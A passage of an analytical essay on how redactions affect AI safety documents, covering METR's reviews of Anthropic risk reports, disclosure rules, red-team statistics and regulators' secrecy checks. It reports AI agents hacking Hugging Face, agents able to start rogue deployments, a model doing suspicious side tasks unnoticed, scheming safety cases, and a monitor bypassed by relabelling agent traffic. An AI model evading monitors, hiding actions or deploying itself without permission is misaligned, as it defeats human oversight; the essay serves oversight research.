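
METR worded the last criterion in terms of its disagreements with Anthropic, but in practice it counted any redaction that affected its assessment. The broader test is more useful because a redacted fact may support the developer's argument, in which case readers who can't see it should be less convinced than the reviewer is.

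Both material redactions were of this kind. Anthropic argued partly that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so experience with Sonnet 3.7 was a fair guide to Opus 4. Anthropic redacted one piece of evidence for this, an estimate of the scale-up in effective compute, which is the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It also redacted details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which readers would need to judge whether an argument mostly about Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1.

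METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the scale-up and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers therefore learned what kind of evidence existed, but not its contents. METR still considered the cuts appropriate because details of how Anthropic developed its models would plausibly help competitors.

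That judgment is open to question. A rounded range would have disclosed little sensitive detail and still let readers know whether Opus 4 used, say, twice or twenty times the effective compute of its predecessor. METR also couldn't directly verify the estimate, so the public had to rely on METR, which had to rely on Anthropic's calculation.

On other points, METR gave readers assurance they couldn't have obtained themselves. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where the text was missing, so readers could trust that the company hadn't cut anything else. It also stated that its agreement about Opus 4.1 relied on redacted information.

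Overall, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It thought Anthropic had been overconfident in places, because Opus 4 might have learned to act on misaligned goals without ever writing about them, though METR considered this unlikely. METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor ones in the published version, after Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points.

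### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies the same four criteria to five redactions. Anthropic had marked each redaction with a footnote, so readers could tell which were commercial, even though its general note on redactions didn't distinguish between the reasons for them.

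Anthropic labelled four of the cuts as protecting intellectual property. METR broadly accepted this but noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic made the fifth cut for "public safety reasons", and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. Only someone with the full text could have noticed either problem. Both would matter more under SB 53, whose list of grounds for redaction leaves out general commercial sensitivity and separates cybersecurity from public safety.

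METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside, but didn't say which one.

Much of what METR learned was in neither version of the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR dropped three criticisms because of the answers. METR shared some of this information with readers but didn't review whether Anthropic should have included it in the report.

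Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR in a private answer that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A reviewer who checked only the redactions might never have learned of these problems.

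Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's draft review and sent the new version on 3 March. In a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR reached the same verdict on the same five redactions but dropped two significant and six minor objections to the argument. METR (2026) nevertheless recommends the first review, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. That is sensible, since someone who read only the second review might not realise how much Anthropic had improved the report after outside criticism.

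METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its two major objections to the evidence were that Anthropic hadn't examined closely enough whether the model recognised tests as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

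### A sound conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR's next review, of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, was more critical. Anthropic argued in that chapter that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research in any field.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests were no longer informative. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

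Anthropic showed METR the questions and summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.
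- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, which may have put pressure on them to lower their estimates.
- The survey's title and opening line told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

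One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. The other fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. In its original review, METR (2026) classed the miscount as a significant issue. It later updated its review, expecting Anthropic to correct the sentence.

The misleading sentence was an ordinary summary of non-public evidence, with nothing to show that anything was missing. METR found the problem because it could compare the sentence with what had happened in the survey. No redaction was involved. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any cuts in the chapter, and the five hidden passages METR lists among its evidence come from the earlier sabotage report.

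METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and because after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Reviewers won't have a record of public use before a model's launch, and they will never have one for a model that a company uses only internally.

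### Four companies in one report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of checking a document that a company had written. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to stop.

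Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report only after those decisions. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

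METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted additional information important to the report's conclusions. This tells readers less than METR's review of the pilot sabotage report, which showed where each cut was. In this report, METR marked a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that it had also removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims without marking the cuts, so readers can't tell how many there were or which companies they concerned.

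The companies could also leave the project silently at any point before they approved the release of non-public information, so the public wouldn't know if a fifth had taken part and withdrawn. A company's absence from the report therefore doesn't show that it refused to take part, and the four that remained may be the ones with the least to hide.

METR acknowledged how much it depended on the companies' goodwill. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious safety comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Each condition is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot an excellent step forward, though it wants later assessments to have clearer standards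 for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Who controls the reviewer's own text?

Companies can also cut parts of a reviewer's own report. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 is an early example. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a comment on the online forum LessWrong. They covered details of the assurance checklist and its exact wording, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He wrote that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for a company to review a public document that METR hadn't intended as robust formal oversight.

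OpenAI had more control over METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover. According to Redwood Research (2026), the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation.

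METR and OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers can tell which words came from the agents. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI.

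| METR publication | Company's control over the text | Cuts to METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review before publication | Checklist details, reasoning extracts, context on an interim report |
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Review before publication, informally understood to cover only confidential information | None |
| Opus 4.6 reviews, 2026 | Redaction, and a veto on publication | One minor issue reworded |
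| Automated-research reviews, 2026 | Redaction, and a veto on publication | None |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approval of non-public facts, but not of the report | Unknown number, mostly unmarked |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, except general scope and terms | Reasoning extracts and some figures |

These controls mostly come from non-disclosure agreements. METR thought it reasonable for Anthropic to review its 2025 text, given how sensitive the material was, and Anthropic made no changes. The 2026 veto is harder to defend because it did not serve to protect secrets, which Anthropic could have redacted. METR said that the arrangement was still a pilot and that it aims to limit future publication reviews to redactions.

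Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its veto, but the reviewer knew about it while writing. The veto was less dangerous because the terms let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have asked why if no review had appeared. Companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no veto, but if one had withdrawn silently, outsiders would have had no similar sign that something was missing.

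### Access, payment and a small pool of reviewers

METR says on its website that it doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept free access to models. In the Hugging Face investigation it used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's API credits, which pay for running the company's models. These credits aren't income, and METR could hardly have analysed more than a thousand very long transcripts without them. But they show that an evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company, because it can't do a review without the company's models, documents and staff.

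A company can also decide when to ask for a review, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers may be more willing to commission one when they expect favourable findings. They also describe how limited access affected the Hugging Face investigation, in which the evaluators couldn't run the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour.

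METR's main reply to concerns about its independence is that harsh treatment could discourage companies from volunteering information. In its report on Hugging Face, METR admitted that it had worried about making companies less willing to bring in outsiders after a serious incident, and that this had influenced its judgment calls on drafting and redactions, but it stood by its substantive claims. The worry is legitimate, because other companies would have noticed if OpenAI had received much worse publicity for cooperating than it would have for staying silent.

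But the same reasoning would justify going easy on a company in almost any voluntary review, and outsiders can't measure how lenient the reviewer was. The argument is much weaker when the law requires the review, as Illinois will from 2028 for compliance with the section of its act that requires a framework. METR has also acknowledged that its practices in the 2025 pilot wouldn't have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

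Few people could replace METR. A reviewer needs to understand how companies train and monitor frontier models, and many people who do have worked for one of those companies or might want to. Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket ban on reviewers with past connections to a developer impractical and undesirable because there are so few experts. They suggest disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating reviewers, and making reviewers wait before they can join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Rotation works only if there are enough reviewers, and a waiting period makes it harder to recruit them.

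The small pool of reviewers also makes their mistakes harder to catch. METR wrote every review in the table above, so a consistent error, such as underrating how useful a rounded compute figure would be to the public, could appear in all of them. A second organisation with the same access might disagree, but Anthropic's internal reviewers are the only others known to have seen the full pilot report and published an opinion.

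### Promises that would limit the developer

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to part of this process and gives a reviewer almost the full text. But the main duty to appoint a reviewer depends on a model crossing the automated-research threshold. Anthropic says no model has, so METR's reviews so far seem to have been voluntary.

The trigger for the duty to appoint a reviewer is also somewhat circular. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and METR's harshest criticism concerned the evidence for that decision. If the survey of 16 employees had wrongly cleared a model, a review would have been compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust had requested one.

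In September 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a team of outside reviewers with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and commercially sensitive information, as well as other companies' confidential information, but it couldn't redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then committed to giving independent evaluators similar access.

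Amodei's rule against cutting unfavourable findings is the most valuable part, because SB 53 forbids such cuts only indirectly, by listing the permitted grounds for redaction. But many unfavourable findings are commercially sensitive. Alder, for example, could argue that publishing its monitor's miss rate would drive away customers. If "commercially sensitive" covers that, the rule protects very little. A narrower wording would cover only information that competitors could use to improve their own products. Anthropic could also withdraw the promise, just as in July 2026 it stopped promising regular employees the complete text of risk reports.

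### What should embedded reviewers publish?

Charnock and colleagues call this kind of arrangement an embedded assessment. Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually at the developer's offices, and can test its systems as well as read about them. The first was METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and METR found that changing one setting would relabel an agent's traffic and so bypass the monitor. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours.

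A reviewer who read only the full text of a safety document would probably have missed both problems, because the document might accurately describe how Anthropic meant the monitor to work, and every redaction in it might be justified.

Evaluators would share their full findings with the developer, and Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what the public might see:

1. **Nothing.** The public wouldn't know that an assessment took place. This protects secrets best but puts no public pressure on the developer to fix anything.
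2. **A statement that it took place.** Evaluators would name the developer and give the purpose and dates. Readers might wrongly take this as a sign that the company's practices are adequate.
3. **A summary report.** This would add the main findings, the access the evaluators had, the limitations and the recommendations, but not the evidence in detail.
4. **A detailed report.** This would also explain the methods, evidence and reasoning, so that readers could tell well-supported conclusions from tentative ones.

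They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors and a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The developer would then publish its response, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. These terms go beyond METR's agreement with OpenAI, which let the company redact any non-public information outside the agreed description of the work.

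An optional exit clause would undo much of this by letting the developer block the findings as long as it disclosed the assessment's purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues think the clause might persuade more companies to take part, but recognise that it would also let a developer suppress bad findings and leave the public with only the second option. The public would at least know that the developer had blocked a report, which it wouldn't know after a silent exit, and customers or journalists could draw their own conclusions. The clause might make sense for a first trial, but it would be hard to justify for a company that has already promised permanent access.

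Even with good publication terms, courts or other authorities might force an evaluator to hand over unredacted documents, so developers may be reluctant to share them. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle such demands, including when to notify the developer and seek a protective order. They also propose protecting evaluators from lawsuits over testing within the agreed scope and preserving any whistleblowing rights evaluators have.

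The proposal would also let an evaluator escalate a serious finding that it can't publish, first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the problem remained unresolved. In exceptional cases, a government body could receive a largely unredacted report, though Charnock and colleagues expect this to be hard to secure while assessments are voluntary.

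If the developer and the evaluators can't resolve a disagreement, they could publish it alongside the findings. The developer could still withhold the text, since no independent person would rule on a disputed redaction, but readers would know that someone who had read it objected.

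## Can a reader judge a safety argument with parts missing?

Developers publish most safety documents without a reviewer's assessment of what they cut, so readers have to judge the remaining text themselves. How well they can do that depends on which part of the argument is missing.

### Finding the claim that fails

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a hierarchy of claims that together imply an objective, such as a yearly chance below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The reader should presume that the system is unsafe, then check whether the claims do imply the objective and whether the evidence supports each claim.

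If a safety argument's conclusion depends on every claim, a reader can't be more confident in the conclusion than in the weakest claim. Suppose an argument has five independent claims, and a reader who has seen all the evidence thinks each is 95% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 77%. If the developer removes the evidence for one claim and the reader can then give it only a 50% chance, the chance that all five are true falls to 41%.

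Some safety arguments can still support their conclusion with one part missing. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind claimed that a model would need two abilities to do this: the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It argued from tests that Gemini lacked at least one of them. Without the stealth tests, the awareness tests could still have supported the conclusion. But a reader who couldn't see why harm requires these abilities would have no reason to accept either set of tests as evidence for it.

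Six outside reviewers, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, challenged that requirement in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used the method of Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), searching systematically for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. DeepMind had inferred the need for exceptional stealth from a claim that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and the reviewers found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth,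 only access to an important system whose ordinary controls failed.

The CrowdStrike example is better, since Knight Capital's loss fell short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, but a saboteur would only need to make a harmful change look as ordinary as the changes that caused them.

Apart from a clarification at the start and comments it was invited to make on the draft, DeepMind gave the reviewers almost no help. They could criticize the claim because DeepMind had published it, but they had to guess at whatever it hadn't spelled out. They wrote their own definition of severe harm, and they couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Critics who have to fill such gaps are partly criticizing their own reconstruction of the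 argument, and the developer can always answer that it meant something else.

A missing comparison can do as much damage as a missing premise. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues had proposed. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it had improved somewhat. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (The human score on one test came from a harder version, which flatters the model there.)

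OpenAI's report on its o3 model said that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

Neither report warned readers about these gaps. Outsiders could fill them only because someone else had published the missing figures. They couldn't do this for the private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report, which gave no sample question.

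### Thirty attempts or three hundred?

Suppose a developer writes that "extensive testing found no failure" but redacts the number of attempts. Without that number, a reader can't calculate the upper limit on the failure rate, which at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of independent attempts. If the true rate were at that limit, testing would find no failures only about 5% of the time.

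| Attempts, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | Failures in a million similar requests, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 74% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 5% | about 10,000 |

The last column uses the calculation in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests. If a model fails once in every hundred attempts, its developer would probably see no failures in 30 attempts but would almost certainly see at least one in 300. Both results fit the sentence about extensive testing, so a reader can't safely conclude more from it than a test of 30 attempts would show, and perhaps not even that.

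The developer could restore the argument by writing "at least 300 attempts", or by stating that the tests put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Neither version reveals what the testers tried or how the safeguards work. A range is useful only if its lower end is high enough. "Between 300 and 1,000 attempts" is nearly as good as the exact figure, but "between 30 and 1,000" leaves the reader with an upper limit of 10% on the failure rate.

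Anyone can convert a stated limit back into a rough number of attempts, so a developer willing to publish the limit has no good security or commercial reason to redact that number. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the developer can also work out the limit before testing, and so know how strong a claim a clean result would support.

The limit holds only if the attempts are independent and representative. If testers reword each of 30 ideas ten times, their 300 attempts may provide little more evidence than 30, so the developer should also give the number of distinct approaches. Representative attempts resemble the requests the model will get in use, which is hard to arrange when some users are attackers who look for the weakest point and keep trying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), attacks that seemed not to work produced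 harmful output when repeated enough times. A 1% limit from ordinary requests therefore shows little about the risk from a determined attacker. The paper partly addresses this with a method for predicting failures in a much larger deployment from the riskiest requests in a small test.

The strength of red-team evidence also depends on the testers' skill. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, its failure is as much evidence of safety as running about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, in search of a one-in-a-thousand failure, and finding none. If the same team would also break 90% of safe models, its failure is no evidence of safety. So when a developer reports that expert testers couldn't break a model, readers need to know how often those testers succeed against other models. Publishing that figure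 would rarely expose their methods.

For the rarest harms, no realistic number of tests is enough. Kaur assumes that a developer can run at most 100,000 independent attempts. If a reader is comparing a given failure rate with one half as high, and the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 attempts without a failure would less than double the odds in favour of the lower rate. A developer who argues that a model will almost never help with a catastrophic attack therefore needs other evidence, and publishing the number of tests passed would mostly show readers how little the tests contributed.

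Testers often find failures and fix them, and the developer then claims that few kinds of failure remain undiscovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before. The limit stays valid however long they go on testing. In an experiment with 538 categories of failure, it held at every point up to 3,000 observations in 97.3% of trials. A developer could publish this limit without describing any of the failures.

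Medical researchers also question reports that found no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug caused "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

If a developer can't publish any usable version of the evidence, it can still make a smaller claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Authors who can't show their evidence even to confidential reviewers could still describe their experience, but couldn't use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. For example, they could write that their testers found no failure, but not that the failure rate is acceptably low. The rule is sensible,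 but nobody can reject a system card the way conference reviewers can reject a paper.

### What can a reader infer from silence?

Some developers give no number, range or limit. Economists have studied what buyers should conclude when a seller could prove its quality but doesn't, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the main results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that if proof is free and everyone knows the seller has it, sellers disclose nearly everything.

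Suppose the quality of each developer's safety evidence has a score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Readers learn the true score of any developer that publishes, and assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones. If nobody published, readers would assume every developer scored 50, so those above 50 would gain by publishing. The rest would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the very worst stayed silent.

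Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the model in 1983. For an AI developer, this might be the value of what rivals learn. Suppose it is 10 points. A developer now publishes only if its score minus 10 is higher than the score readers assume for a silent developer. If the cut-off for publishing is *t*, silent developers average *t*/2. A developer at the cut-off does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* − 10 = *t*/2, and *t* = 20. In general, the cut-off is twice the cost.

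| Cost of disclosure | Developers who stay silent | Score readers give to silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 25 | Those below 50 | 25 |
| 50 or more | All of them | 50 |

A developer with a score of 45 publishes when publishing costs 10 but stays silent when it costs 25. Readers then can't tell it from a developer with a score of 5, so they give the better developer too little credit and the worse one too much.

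A broad secrecy exemption makes it easier to believe that a developer's secrets are valuable, without making them more valuable. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing causes a commercial loss equivalent to 10 points. If the law lets any developer cite commercial sensitivity without a check, readers may come to think the loss is 25 points. They would then expect every developer scoring above 50 to publish, and assume that silent developers average 25. Since the actual loss is 10, only developers scoring above 35 gain by publishing. The silent ones therefore average 17.5, and readers trust them more than they should.

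The law should exempt only information that would be harmful to reveal. If it protected network designs but not the number of red-team attempts, readers could infer little from a missing design but would have reason to worry if the number of attempts were missing. California's requirement that developers describe each redaction also helps, because it gives readers some basis for judging how much harm publication would have done.

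Lawmakers can also penalise companies for staying silent. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) gives the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. In the model, when disclosure costs 25 points, an expected penalty of 15 points for silence would lower the cut-off from 50 to 20. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is unlikely to deter a company worth hundreds of billions, especially if nobody notices the silence.

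In 1985 Ronald Dye considered a seller who may have nothing to disclose. Similarly, a developer that publishes no test result might be hiding a bad one, or might never have run the test. Suppose that publishing is free, that half of developers have never tested, and that readers assume those developers would average 50 out of 100. Developers that have tested then do better to stay silent if they scored below about 41, because readers can't tell them from developers with no result. If 90% of developers have tested and readers know it, this cut-off falls to about 24.

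Readers would learn a lot if developers said whether the missing evidence exists. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer that withholds evidence say that it exists and explain its role in the argument. Birch is the invented developer that left its monitor's miss rate out of its framework. Following this advice, Birch would write "we have measured how often our monitor misses staged attempts, and we are withholding the figure".

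Crediting an untested developer with 50 is also generous, because some companies may avoid testing for fear of the result. Buhl and colleagues describe a presumption that a system is unsafe unless there is evidence that it is safe. Readers who follow that presumption don't accept the claim, so they needn't estimate anything from the developer's silence.

The model makes several assumptions that don't hold neatly for safety documents:

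- **Developers can stay silent but can't lie.** Bans on false statements push in this direction, but readers can rarely check a published figure.
- **Everyone knows what disclosure costs, and it is the same for all.** *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) estimates that companies' costs are high on average, vary widely and are hidden from outsiders. It also disputes that costs always produce silence. In its model, a company that can't afford proof can reveal its quality by visibly spending exactly what that quality is worth, though it is hard to picture an AI developer doing this.
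- **Each developer has one score and acts alone.** A real document contains hundreds of facts, and a developer may disclose more if its competitors do.
- **Readers are properly sceptical.** In experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, people published favourable information and withheld the rest, as the theory predicts. But many of those on the receiving end weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

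The last assumption is probably the most important for AI. Someone who trusts a system card too much may never find out, so readers get little of the feedback that made people in the experiments more careful. Sellers can also publish a great deal and still hide what matters. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes sellers who advertise favourable test scores while under-reporting limitations and safety risks, or who bury bad news in complicated documents. The cut-offs in the table are therefore only illustrations. The direction they show is more reliable, because any plausible excuse for silence helps weak developers avoid detection.

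### Do authors write more honestly in private?

Confidential filing should produce fuller documents because the author has less to lose. The EU's Model Report must include random samples of test results, which few companies would post online. Officials can also ask follow-up questions. This helped METR, an outside evaluator, when a private answer from Anthropic revealed problems with a published experiment. But that case doesn't clearly show that confidentiality makes companies more candid, because Anthropic let METR publish the problems and might have admitted them publicly if asked.

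The claim about candour also holds that authors write less when they expect public criticism. Barrett and colleagues worried that their own review might discourage developers from publishing safety cases, so they tried to keep it constructive, but they didn't measure any such effect. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40 out of 100 in 2025, and that their weighted figure for flagship developers fell nine points in a year. Growing caution among authors could explain these results, but so could ordinary competition. Anthropic published its long August 2026 risk report after METR had publicly criticised several of its earlier assessments. This shows that criticism doesn't always stop an author from publishing, but one company's choice doesn't settle whether authors generally write less when they expect it.

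The main danger of confidential filing is that few people look for mistakes. Buhl and colleagues consider a capable review body essential because errors and the author's own confirmation bias can otherwise badly distort a safety case, citing, among other sources, the official inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They expect regulators to struggle to hire people with enough expertise, and think unusually high salaries may be needed. An understaffed regulator may come to depend on the industry to understand the subject, and outsiders who can't read the safety cases can't easily tell when this has happened.

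They suggest that the regulator could publish guidance on how it reviews safety cases, explain individual decisions, or submit to audits. It could also commission a third party to write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and read it alongside the safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise recommends that people outside the company help search for defeaters. These outside reviews could be confidential, which would address the shortage of critics without publishing the safety case.

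Publication has better direct evidence in its favour, though not much. Barrett and colleagues found a serious weakness in DeepMind's argument in about four person-months, without access to the model. Reed and colleagues used public figures to change the apparent meaning of Google's results. However, these critics came late. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and the review of the safety case appeared in April 2026, when it could no longer affect the model's release. Four person-months is also a lot of unpaid or charity-funded time for one document. Most safety documents will never get that much, whereas a regulator can at least require somebody to read every filing.

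The arguments for disclosure and for secrecy mostly concern different parts of the document, which makes the conflict between them less severe. The most damaging objections to DeepMind's case concerned an undefined term, a vague description of human oversight and a premise with familiar counterexamples. A developer can publish its definitions, premises and reasoning without revealing a filter's design or a dangerous protocol. Barrett and colleagues recommend publishing the argument's structure, assumptions, limitations and thresholds, and at least part of the evidence, while giving trusted reviewers the rest.

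That division protects secrets, but authors may still be less candid in public. Their doubts are part of the reasoning, and the part a company would most like to leave out of the public copy. The AI Office holds the full report behind any summary published under the EU Code, so it could compare the two to measure how much authors hold back in the summary. No study appears to have made this comparison.

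## How do medicines and chemicals regulators check claims of secrecy?

Two regulators in other fields routinely compare what companies file with what they want to keep secret. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the EU, reviews every cut a company wants to make for commercial reasons in its published clinical reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review a share of chemical companies' secrecy claims.

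### Medicines: from filing to publication

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose scientific committee gives an opinion on whether to approve the medicine. Since October 2016 EMA has published much of the clinical evidence in these applications under Policy 0070. The policy's text, *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* (2019), covers the summaries of the evidence and the full report on each study, including its protocol and statistical methods. It doesn't cover the manufacturing section of the application, which contains many of a drug company's most valuable secrets, or the records of individual patients, which EMA planned to deal with in a later phase.

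A company may ask to redact any information that isn't already public if disclosing it "may undermine the legitimate economic interest" of the company. This test is roughly as broad as the "sensitive commercial information" that signatories of the EU Code may remove. But under the policy, clinical data aren't generally confidential, so the company has to argue for an exception. An annex lists the most likely exceptions, such as details of the company's own laboratory methods, plans for future studies, and advice from regulators outside the EU. The number of patients in a trial isn't confidential, though the reasoning behind it sometimes is. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would struggle to justify redacting its number of red-team attempts.

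Quigley (2023), in *Transparency*, explained the timetable to drug companies on EMA's behalf, and EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025) contains the current guidance. For a new medicine, the steps are:

1. On day 121 of the assessment, EMA invites the company to prepare its documents and sends a list of those it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to object to particular documents or pages.
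2. No later than 30 days after the committee's opinion, the company submits copies with its proposed cuts marked. For each document, it fills in a table justifying the commercial cuts.
3. EMA reviews the proposals, which takes up to 84 days, and consults the company where they disagree.
4. The company submits a final version that follows EMA's conclusions, and declares that these are the same reports the scientists assessed.
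5. EMA publishes the reports within 120 days of the opinion.

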